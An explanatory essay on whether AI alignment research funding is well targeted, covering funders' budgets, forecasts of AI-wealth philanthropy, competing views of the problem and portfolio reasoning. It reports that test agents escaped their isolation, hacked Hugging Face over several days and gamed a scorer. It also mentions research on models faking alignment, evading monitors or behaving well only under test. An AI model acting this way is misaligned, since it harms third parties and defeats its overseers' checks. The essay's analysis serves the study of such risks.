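# Is large-scale spending on AI alignment research well targeted when the problem is poorly understood?

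## Alignment research, its funding and what is uncertain

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Alignment research is the technical work on that task. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes evaluating AI systems, computer security, policy and training people for all of this work. AI companies, philanthropic foundations, universities and some governments fund alignment research, and the sums have grown quickly. Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is and what sort of problem it is. Some regard it as an engineering problem, some as a gap in basic theory, and others think the main danger lies outside the technical problem. Whether the money goes to the right work depends on which of them is right, or at least on how funders should act while nobody knows.

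### What the research tries to solve

The difficulty starts with how developers make modern AI models, which is by training them rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, first at predicting text and later on the marks that people or other models give to its answers and actions. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can score well while doing something they did not want, and the gap may show only in a situation that training never covered.

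In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. The models worked as agents, taking actions on computers by themselves over long stretches, and OpenAI believed that it had isolated them. They got out and carried on a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Coefficient Giving mentions the hack in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) because it funds a group that helped to investigate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and also investigated, concluded in August 2026 that the attack seemed to serve mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. The testers intended them to show their skill on the set tasks, but the agents apparently pursued something closer to a good score. The episode was also a security failure, because the models escaped the test environment,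 and this overlap between alignment and security is one reason why budgets for alignment alone are hard to find.

Alignment researchers do roughly four kinds of work. Some develop training methods, looking for better ways to give feedback so that a model learns the intended behaviour rather than an imitation that scores equally well. Interpretability researchers search the numbers inside a model for patterns that correspond to concepts, plans or goals. Evaluators put a model in constructed situations, including some where it could gain by misbehaving, and record what it does. Theorists ask what words like "goal" or "honest" should mean for a machine, and try to prove when a given method of training or checking it would work.

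### The money so far

Nearly all published figures cover AI safety as a whole, not just alignment research. Most come from Coefficient Giving or from *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder and gives away mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The two sources are not independent, because Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and the guide's author used to work at Coefficient.

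| Period | Amount | Whose money | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | about $9 million | all donors | AI safety | 80,000 Hours |
| 2024 | $168 million committed | Coefficient | technical AI safety, security, field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million committed | Coefficient | the same | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | over $400 million | Coefficient | AI safety, exact scope unstated | 80,000 Hours |
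| 2026 | over $1 billion, on current course | Coefficient | technical AI safety, security, field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| All years to mid-2026 | under $5 billion, a guess | all philanthropy | AI safety | 80,000 Hours |

Field-building here means recruiting and training people and starting organisations. Of the two figures for 2025, $351 million is the better one to compare with the figures for 2024 and 2026, because Coefficient counted all three in the same way. Coefficient gave the higher 2025 figure to 80,000 Hours privately. That figure probably includes more kinds of work, such as policy, though neither source explains the gap.

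These figures are commitments, and the money is often spent in later years. In August 2026 alone Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its recent grants include over $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, for two years of work, $68 million to Epoch AI for three years, and $160 million for a new alignment organisation, Resolution. So a good part of the billion dollars committed in 2026 will pay for work in 2027 and after. The total also covers more than alignment research. Epoch, for example, collects data on the pace of AI progress, which is useful to people who work on safety but is not an attempt to align anything. Coefficient gives one sum for technical safety, security and field-building, and the share that goes to alignment research could be most of it or well under half.

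The $5 billion guess is best read as a ceiling. 80,000 Hours reasoned that Coefficient had given a little over $6 billion to all causes by mid-2026, more than half of it outside AI safety, and that no other funder in the field is close to its size. But Coefficient's commitments for 2024 and 2025 add up to only $519 million, and it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, so the true total may be well below $5 billion.

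Government funding is more uneven. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute, and the US National Science Foundation provided $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy. Estimates of universities' own spending depend almost entirely on which researchers are counted. Universities contribute perhaps $220,000 a year if the count covers only academics with ties to the philanthropic safety community, but the figure can reach $64 million if it includes everyone whose work on reliable or transparent machine learning might bear on the problem.

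The largest gap in the funding data is spending by the AI companies themselves. The best available estimate multiplies the number of people on safety teams by a typical salary, then doubles the result to cover equipment, offices and other costs. With team sizes from about 2023 (10 to 40 people at Anthropic, 5 to 20 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 5 to 15 at a smaller company, Conjecture), this gives around $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That is almost certainly far too low for 2026, because the companies have grown many times over and experiments on the largest models use more computing power than doubling salaries would cover. Even the companies would find it hard to produce a newer figure, because work that makes a model do what its user meant also makes it easier to sell. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company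 houses its safety and interpretability research in the business because it has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value".

Spending on AI itself is far larger. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is about nine times what Coefficient plans to commit to its safety portfolio in the whole year. By the autumn, Anthropic had also promised about $895 billion in future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported from the company's filing. The comparison gives little more than a sense of proportion, because part of that computing power serves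 customers, some of it runs safety experiments, and there is no rule for what share of an industry's costs should go to safety research.

### Forecasts of new money

AI companies have made many of their founders and staff rich, and several of these people have promised to give away most of their wealth. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He compares this to four or five Gates Foundations, but cautions that the figure is a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year once the companies are public (cited by 80,000 Hours). Both forecasts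 cover giving to all causes, not just AI safety or alignment.

Half of Berger's condition has now been met, because Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. It also reported that the shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at over $2 trillion, before falling to around $95 that afternoon. OpenAI has not listed. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reported the delay in September and quoted Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". By 1 December, OpenAI was expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion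 after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Anthropic, its co-founders and its staff have made large pledges, most of them so far unfulfilled. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. About half the staff have pledged shares to charity under a scheme in which the company matches their pledges, at three to one for early employees, as *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes. In October Anthropic added a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and a further 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Together these commitments come to roughly a fifth of the company, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Anthropic commits 5 percent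 of its stock* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The fund's 5% would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion, and $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion that the offer price implies when staff options and similar claims on shares are included. Turning shares into grants will take time. The Tech Portal reported that most existing holders may not sell for up to 180 days and the co-founders for up to a year, though ordinary employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day.

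OpenAI's counterpart is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and owns 26% of it. Olson valued that stake at about $130 billion in October, which is consistent with a company valuation of $500 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI now seeks, a 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion, or less if new investors have diluted it. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health and what it calls AI resilience, and at least $1 billion in 2026 across life sciences, jobs, community programmes and other areas, according to Observer (2026). In 2024 it gave away only about $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

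Nobody knows how much of this money will reach alignment research. The one worked example Anthropic gives for its new fund is the effect of AI on jobs, and it says that safety research will stay inside the company. OpenAI's foundation has named health as a major focus. Ransohoff expects the new donors to rely less on measurement than Bill Gates's generation did and more on "squishier instruments like taste", a phrase quoted in Semafor's *How will the tech barons be remembered?* Even a small fraction of the money would be enough to change the field, since one fortieth of Berger's $40 billion equals everything Coefficient plans to commit to its safety portfolio this year. Most of the new money would also rise and fall with the share prices of the companies whose systems the research is about, and Stan thinks nobody has yet taken this into account.

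### Three things nobody knows

People who say that alignment is "poorly understood" may mean any of three things.

People who call alignment poorly understood may mean that nobody knows how hard it is. The methods developers already use, applied with more care, may be enough, or the problem may need decades of work by the best mathematicians alive. Statements from a single company can support either view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on the day of the company's listing that "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Three weeks earlier, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's prospectus treated alignment mostly as "prosaic", an everyday engineering matter. He took this for an effort to sound like a normal company.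 Mowshowitz is a critic with firm views of his own, so his summary shows how one informed reader took the document more than what Anthropic's researchers believe.

They may mean instead that nobody knows which sub-problems need solving, how these depend on each other, or what kind of work can solve them. Suppose that a future model can recognise when it is being tested, and behaves well only then. Evaluation alone would give false reassurance, and its results would be useful only if interpretability could show what the model was doing internally. If models cannot recognise tests, or if a better training method stops them from learning to, evaluation may be enough without interpretability. Researchers divide the problem into sub-problems differently, and some doubt that anyone has yet found a usable division.

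The difficulty of a problem does not always match how clearly it is structured. Finding the prime factors of an enormous number is very hard, but mathematicians know exactly what a solution looks like and can check one in moments. A fault in a large computer program may take weeks to find and only a minute to repair. Extra money helps with both, but it pays for more computing power and better methods in the first case and for more people looking in different places in the second.

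It is also uncertain how long researchers have. That depends on how soon AI systems become powerful enough for an alignment failure to do grave damage, which depends more on the AI industry than on alignment research. The head of Coefficient's work on AI safety, whose own estimate has shortened, wrote that many experts now think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years. The reasons given for the shorter estimate were fast progress in what models can do, the rise of AI agents that write software, the companies' revenue growth and daily use of the tools. The head of AI safety also called these projections uncertain and said most of the work is worth doing even if the change takes much longer. Coefficient hedges by having one team plan for the case in which only a few years remain, while the others spread their grants across different possible arrival dates.

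The value of alignment research depends on both how hard the problem is and how much time is left to solve it. Researchers may be more likely to solve a very hard problem in forty years than a moderately hard one in three. A research programme that addresses the right sub-problem but needs fifteen years to produce results is worth a great deal if forty years remain and almost nothing if only three do.

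### Four views of the problem

Most positions on how to spend the money grow out of one of four views of what alignment is. Many people hold a mixture.

On the iteration view, alignment is an engineering problem that developers solve by finding and fixing failures in successive systems. Each generation of models resembles the last closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Engineers can learn what to repair even from an unwelcome incident such as the July hack. Money should therefore go to people who build, test and correct real systems, and to the computing power they need.

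People who hold the oversight-limit view agree that such fixing works, but only until AI systems surpass the people checking them. After that, reviewers may be unable to tell sound work from work that is merely convincing, so failures can stay hidden, and some may do irreversible harm. Supporters of this view think the most valuable research is on ways for weaker checkers to supervise stronger systems, and that it has to be ready before AI systems reach that point.

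The missing-theory view is that the field lacks basic concepts. Its proponents think that no one has satisfactorily explained what it means for a trained system to have a goal, or what happens to its goals as it becomes more capable, and that experiments on current systems will not provide an explanation. A funder with this view would pay for slow conceptual and mathematical work, much of which may produce no results for years.

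People who hold the institutions view think the main danger lies more in how companies and states build, deploy and govern AI than in an unsolved technical problem. A company under pressure from rivals may release a system before it has used the safety methods that already exist. Tuna, who also funds much technical work, raises a similar concern in Forbes India's *Change agents*, saying that managing the risks takes "coordination across companies and across countries" and that institutions may struggle to keep up. On this view, money should go to regulation, outside scrutiny and international agreement at least as much as to laboratories.

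The first two views differ mainly over whether there is a limit to what checking can do. Unlike both, the missing-theory view is that the sub-problems visible today are not the right ones. On the institutions view, even a full technical solution could leave most of the danger.

### What "well targeted" means

Alignment funding is well targeted if it pays for work on sub-problems that must be solved, the work arrives in time to matter, and no available alternative would do more good with the same money. Excellent research can fail any of these tests. It may solve a problem that didn't need solving, arrive five years after the systems it was meant for, or cost more than another way of achieving the same safety, such as better computer security or an agreement to build more slowly.

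None of this is a question about the total. People often argue as if the field were either short of money or wasting it, but it can easily be doing both. Take an invented case with two sub-problems, A and B, where safety requires a solution to both. Assume that every $10 million spent on either adds five percentage points to the chance of solving it, and that the two efforts succeed or fail independently. The chance of solving both is then:

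| Division of the money | $100 million in total | $200 million in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on A, 10% on B | 45% × 5% = 2.25% | 90% × 10% = 9% |
| Half on each | 25% × 25% = 6.25% | 50% × 50% = 25% |

A field that starts in the top left corner has too little money and spends it badly. Doubling the budget without changing how it is divided raises the chance of success to 9%. Dividing the original budget evenly raises it to 6.25%. Doing both raises it to 25%, more than either change alone would suggest.

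If solving either A or B is enough, the lopsided division of $100 million gives a 47.75% chance that at least one effort succeeds, and the even division gives 43.75%. The lopsided division was a mistake in the first case but is slightly better here, although the budget, the researchers and the quality of their work are the same. A funder who sees nine tenths of the money going to A cannot tell whether that is a mistake without knowing whether both problems must be solved or only one.

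## The case for funding many approaches now

Even if funders cannot tell which sub-problems matter, the stakes are a reason to fund many approaches now rather than wait until somebody finds out. If an AI system more capable than its makers pursued goals that conflicted with theirs, the damage could be enormous and possibly permanent, so research that lowers the chance even slightly may be worth far more than it costs. Passing over the one project that mattered could be worse than losing money on ten useless ones, because a funder may get no second chance.

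Time may also be short. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His company sells such models, and progress may slow, but the argument holds even if there is only a fair chance that the pace continues. Nobody can assemble a research field at the last moment. Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly partly because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money today worth more to them than the same money in two years.

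In early 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined an alignment team at OpenAI, argued that far too few people were working on the problem. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. The head count is now badly out of date. Aschenbrenner thought the lack of progress was almost no evidence that alignment was unsolvable, because nobody had tried as hard to solve it as OpenAI had tried to build GPT-4. He also thought that much of the work being done at the time would be useless for superhuman systems, so he wanted a bigger effort but did not want to fund everything.

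Supporters of spending now argue that people come to understand a problem by working on it. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that people who reason without experiments fix on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. For example, researchers long feared on theoretical grounds that neural networks would get stuck during training at mediocre settings that no small adjustment could improve. That fear proved exaggerated, but researchers were surprised to discover that tiny changes to an image can make a network misread it. Anthropic added that researchers cannot try some safety methods on weak models. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, needs models that can argue well. Critics answer that experiments draw researchers towards whatever is easiest to measure.

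Nobody knows which approach will last, including the people who lead the research. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme and that there is little evidence against this. He was using a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and Apollo to P versus NP, an unsolved question in computer science. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet superhuman. A method that works today may fail on stronger systems, while a disappointing one may prove useful later. Funders should therefore support many approaches and look for ones that would fail for different reasons.

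### Anthropic's three scenarios

In 2023 Anthropic sorted possible futures by how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and described a different role for its research in each. It judged that difficulty against two existing training methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on people's ratings, and Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the rating using written principles.

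| Scenario | What would be true | What the research would be for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely enough; the main dangers are misuse and social disruption | Showing that systems are safe, bringing benefits sooner, helping policymakers |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identifying the risks, then finding and spreading safe ways to train powerful systems |
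| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Proving that safety methods fail, so that the world's institutions stop its development |

Anthropic aimed its programme mainly at the intermediate scenario, where it expected research to make the most difference. This is a better rule than backing the most likely scenario, since money does little good if things would turn out well or badly regardless. But a funder needs at least rough probabilities to apply this rule, and Anthropic published none, so outsiders cannot check whether its mix of projects fits its beliefs.

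It is also hard to tell which scenario is real, since models might pass even very hard tests either because alignment is easy or because they have learned to appear aligned. Anthropic therefore made what it called a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations. Success might make systems safer and let researchers distinguish the best case from the worst.

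Anthropic has since changed its position in two ways. In 2023 it did not consider the available systems an imminent concern. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), though he called the odds good if people act decisively and carefully. The second change matters more for the portfolio. Later in 2023 Anthropic publicly promised, as it had planned, to build models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026, Semafor reported, it dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

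In the pessimistic scenario, alignment research does good only if somebody stops building AI because of it. Anthropic has made its own stopping depend partly on its lead over its rivals, which makes the research less valuable in that scenario. Governments, or companies acting together, could still respond to the evidence, but the value of the research would then depend heavily on whether they did.

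### Why the reasons for failure matter

OpenAI has given a similar reason for funding outside research. In February 2026 it granted $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project, a fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its own researchers concentrate on methods meant to keep pace with its models, and that it learns a good deal by releasing systems gradually and strengthening safeguards as it goes. It wanted outsiders to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" that would matter if today's dominant methods did not scale as expected. The grant is a hedge, since OpenAI's main approach is close to the iteration view. OpenAI did not say how much it spends on that approach, so outsiders cannot judge the relative size of the hedge.

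It matters that the projects are uncorrelated, because adding more of them helps less when they all rely on the same assumption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each project has a 5% chance of working and that one success is enough. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* projects works is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Now suppose that they all rely on the same assumption, such as that lessons from today's models carry over to far more capable ones, and that this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If each project has a 10% chance of working when the assumption holds and no chance when it doesn't, its overall chance is still 5%. But the chance of at least one success is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

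| Number of projects | Independent | All relying on one assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 60 | 95% | 50% |

If all the projects rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of holding, adding more projects cannot raise the chance of success above 50%. But if ten of the sixty relied on a different, independent assumption that was equally likely to hold, the chance would rise to about 66% at no extra cost. Those ten could be somewhat weaker than the projects they replaced and still improve the portfolio. If safety requires solving several sub-problems, breadth also matters because somebody has to work on each of them.

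### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a serious attempt to build such a portfolio specifically for alignment research. The institute launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, companies and philanthropies that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. By the time it announced its first grants, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined and the total had reached £27 million.

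The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a funding round that drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Assessors judged every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, at most 7.5% of all applications. The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields.

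Three of the projects show the range. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what happens if developers deliberately make a system forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method called Energy Conserving Descent. Current methods can produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The new method follows a known probability distribution, which might let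 them predict and steer the result.

These projects could fail for different reasons. LawZero's checker might be too weak to judge the hypotheses it receives. AI systems might not respond to incentives as the economists' models assume, and the Stanford method might not work at scale or give anyone practical control. If one project failed, a funder would learn little about whether the other two would. But the institute chose these three to illustrate its range, so the full sixty may be more alike. Researchers from different disciplines can also share an assumption, such as that developers will keep training AI systems roughly as they do now.

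### What the largest funder asked for

Coefficient has far more to spend, so its choices affect the field more. Early in 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. In its *Request for Proposals*, it starred its eight favourite areas, warned of a high bar for three, and left the other ten unmarked.

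Seven of the eight favourites consist largely of experiments on current language models. Researchers would, for instance, try to make safety training fail, test whether a misaligned model could evade the people and software monitoring it, or study models that pretend to be aligned during training. The eighth is more mathematical and involves estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to show up in ordinary testing. The high bar applied to proposals to rethink the problem or start afresh, namely new, more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and wholly new plans for aligning superintelligent systems. It did not apply to all theory, since the theoretical study of why models generalise well or badly was among the ten unmarked areas.

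Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual proposals, even though it wrote in the same call that the remaining barriers to aligning superhuman systems were unlikely to be "a straightforward engineering challenge" and seemed to require a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. It also admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew. The high bar may therefore reflect the difficulty of judging such proposals more than a belief that they matter less.

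Most of these projects need not assume the iteration view. Testing whether a misaligned model could escape its monitors, for example, allows for the possibility that training failed, which fits the oversight-limit view at least as well. The experiments do share the narrower assumption that results from today's models will hold, at least roughly, for much stronger ones. People who hold the missing-theory view doubt this. If they are right, most of the favourite areas could disappoint together, much as in the right-hand column of the table above.

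One defence of the mix is that slow work may not arrive in time. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote to *A Call for AI Safety Research*, an earlier copy of the same call, that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques. It thought such research could still matter if AI advanced slowly, if society deliberately slowed it down, or if AI assistants sped up the research. A funder who expects none of these has good reason to prefer experiments, but that forecast could be wrong, and a diversified portfolio would include some fundamental research in case it is.

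More researchers would not automatically bring a wider variety of approaches, because newcomers usually need mentors, who tend to pass on their own research programmes. Funders can reduce this problem by recruiting people who already have their own methods, as the Alignment Project did. Coefficient Giving recently did something similar when it granted $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

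### Small grants and large ones

A broad portfolio can leave each project too small to succeed. The Alignment Project's grants run from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000, enough for a small team but not for work on the scale of an AI company's. The fund also offers computing power and advice from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, but Coefficient gave Resolution alone $160 million, more than four times the whole fund. A promising project will also need money for its next stage. The institute first promised another round for the summer of 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

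Funders can answer the objection by starting small and adding money to whatever goes well. Coefficient has built this into Project Tailwind, a 2026 call for people to found new AI safety organisations. In Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*, the team behind it describes talent as the bottleneck and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. The call covers AI safety as a whole, including counterparts to the certifiers and accident investigators who make aviation safer, so only part of the money will go to alignment research. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the sizes of its grants:

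| Stage | Grant | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Developing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launching and expanding an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Starting an organisation with outstanding founders, or expanding a proven one |

A team whose early tests go well can ask for seed money within three months. Upper limits on funding have risen quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, with a deadline in January 2022, invited bids of up to $1 million over two years, and only for work with deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's models. Tailwind also accepts a wider range of subjects. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have endorsed every idea on its list, but in *Build something important* they also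 ask for better ideas from outside it.

Growth in stages depends on being able to see which projects are going well. Venture capitalists can look at sales, but Tailwind's founders will have no comparable measure. Coefficient Giving warns them that feedback is limited, that experts disagree about fundamental assumptions, and that a catastrophe that never happens is almost impossible to measure. A grantmaker deciding whether to increase funding from $2 million to $20 million will have to rely largely on judgement. If grantmakers judge by the assumptions they already hold, the portfolio will narrow at each stage.

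A shortage of staff has the same effect. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work. The head of its AI governance team explained in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that seeking out founders and persuading them to start something takes much more staff time than assessing applications. One grant of $160 million almost certainly takes less work than several hundred small ones, so a funder with plenty of money and few grantmakers has a reason to make a few large grants, whether or not these support the most varied work. Of all the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has made to reduce global catastrophic risks, most date from 2026. It has also simplified approval, so that a typical grant needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An unusual proposal therefore needs fewer people's agreement than before,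 which should help variety as long as the grantmakers don't all think alike.

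## The case for first working out what the problem is

Grantmakers who rely on their judgement already have some idea of which sub-problems matter, but they often haven't had much time to test it. Supporters of prioritisation research want funders to pay people to work full time on finding out which sub-problems matter. Few of them would stop other alignment research in the meantime, but they want some answers before the largest grants go out, because those grants are hard to undo. A new organisation hires staff, the staff train newcomers in their methods, and within a few years many careers depend on an assumption that nobody examined closely.

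### Predicting the path, then choosing the work

Prioritisation researchers start by predicting how AI systems capable of taking control from people might come about, including how developers will design and deploy them and what companies and governments will do along the way. They then use those predictions to work out which research would help most, which parts of the problem are hardest, and whether there is a way around them. For example, if the first dangerous systems will reason in written English before they act, research on monitoring that reasoning would be very valuable. If they will reason in numbers that nobody can read, interpretability may be a better use of the money. If some necessary part of the problem looks impossible to solve in time, slowing development may be the best plan.

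Most researchers agree that interpretability, better training methods, monitoring and theory are all useful, but they don't know which would achieve most with limited time and money. In 2026 a researcher argued that funders could get usefully better answers at fairly low cost. A donor had told him he might give more to alignment if he knew what would be useful. The researcher mostly does prioritisation work, so he has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and he disclosed it.

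He argues mainly from incentives. People do this thinking in their spare time, while writing grant applications, or as part of a job at a funder or an AI company, and they gain little by publishing it in a form that others can check. Applicants need their own project to sound good. Company staff have reasons to conclude that their employer's approach will work. Funders publish some of their reasoning, usually in brief, but Open Philanthropy admitted that its 2025 list favoured areas its evaluators knew, which suggests that funders have blind spots too. Someone whose whole job is to compare approaches would have less reason to favour one of them, though they would also want the next grant and might lean towards conclusions the funder likes.

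The same researcher guessed that about 0.1% of alignment funding goes to such work, though nobody has counted. If alignment research received, hypothetically, $500 million a year, 0.1% would be $500,000, enough for a few salaries. The share would be higher if it included the time grantmakers spend comparing research areas. The researcher named one clear exception, the AI Futures Project, which is funded to forecast AI development and also models how technical and political efforts might succeed or fail. Even if the guess is ten times too low, the share is only 1%. A funder could increase it several times without noticeably reducing anything else, and the work would pay for itself if it occasionally moved a large grant to a better project.

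### How much longer would safe AI take?

A narrower proposal, from 2023, is to study how hard alignment is, separately from how to solve it, and to measure the difficulty with a ratio that compares two imagined futures.

difficulty ratio = (years to build AGI if nobody builds it until people are more than 95% confident that it is safe) ÷ (years to build AGI in the world as it is)

If AGI is ten years away in the world as it is, a ratio of 1.2 means two extra years and a ratio of 3 means twenty. The table shows the proposal's interpretation of the ratios that different groups implied in 2023, not the groups' own estimates. It also shows what each ratio would mean for a funder.

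| Ratio | Who seemed to hold this view | What a funder should do if it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | Machine learning researchers who dismissed the problem | Spend little on alignment and more on misuse and other dangers |
| 1.1 to 1.5 | Leading companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind | Pay for alignment research, and for testing that could justify a modest delay |
| 2 or more, perhaps far more | Many researchers at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism | Pay for evidence that would convince governments and companies to stop, since the research will not finish in time |

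The right-hand column shows why the answer matters. A funder who believes the top row should make almost none of the same grants as one who believes the bottom row.

Researchers still disagree widely about the problem. Transformer reported that around the start of 2026, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and that David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Only weeks earlier, Hubinger had made his comparison with the Apollo programme in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

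Researchers may be able to discover that alignment is very hard without being close to solving it. Pessimists often reason from general ideas, such as that good behaviour learned in training will not carry over reliably to new situations. Researchers could turn these ideas into predictions about small systems, then try to build systems that hide their goals or change their behaviour abruptly as they become more capable. If alignment is extremely hard, those failures might be fairly easy to produce.

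This is plausible for bad news but much less so for good news. A method that relies on human feedback may work well until systems approach or pass human ability, so a run of successes on weaker systems is little evidence of what happens later. The proposal acknowledged that earlier attempts to find predictions on which optimists and pessimists differ had not gone well. Its author was only 60% confident that its claims were largely right.

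The ratio also mixes the difficulty of alignment with the speed of AI progress. Suppose that safe AGI needs twelve years of work whatever else happens. If AGI is ten years away on the current path, the ratio is 1.2, and if it is three years away, the ratio is 4, although alignment is equally hard in both cases. The ratio suits a funder choosing between research and delay, who needs to know whether the research will finish in time. But two researchers who agree about alignment may give different ratios because they disagree about how fast AI is advancing. A scale of difficulty that leaves dates out, like the ten levels in the series *The AI Alignment and Deployment Problems*, avoids this confusion, but a funder can't use it to judge how much time there is.

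### A field without a shared paradigm

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. They mean that it lacks what Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, called a paradigm, which is the broad agreement in an established science on the important questions, the methods and what counts as an answer. Alignment researchers also disagree about who is doing alignment research.

Nguyen and peterbarnett (June 2026) pointed out in *PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment* that much of the safety community works on other things, such as evaluations, risk assessment, policy and "control", which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were misaligned. They later decided that the title was needlessly provocative and narrowed it to say that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems. A researcher who replied to *PSA* put the number doing direct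 alignment work at "probably a few hundred", including people who study how to supervise stronger systems, how training generalises and what goes on inside models. The estimates differ because the two sides disagree about whether work on today's systems, and on slightly better ones, is work on the problem.

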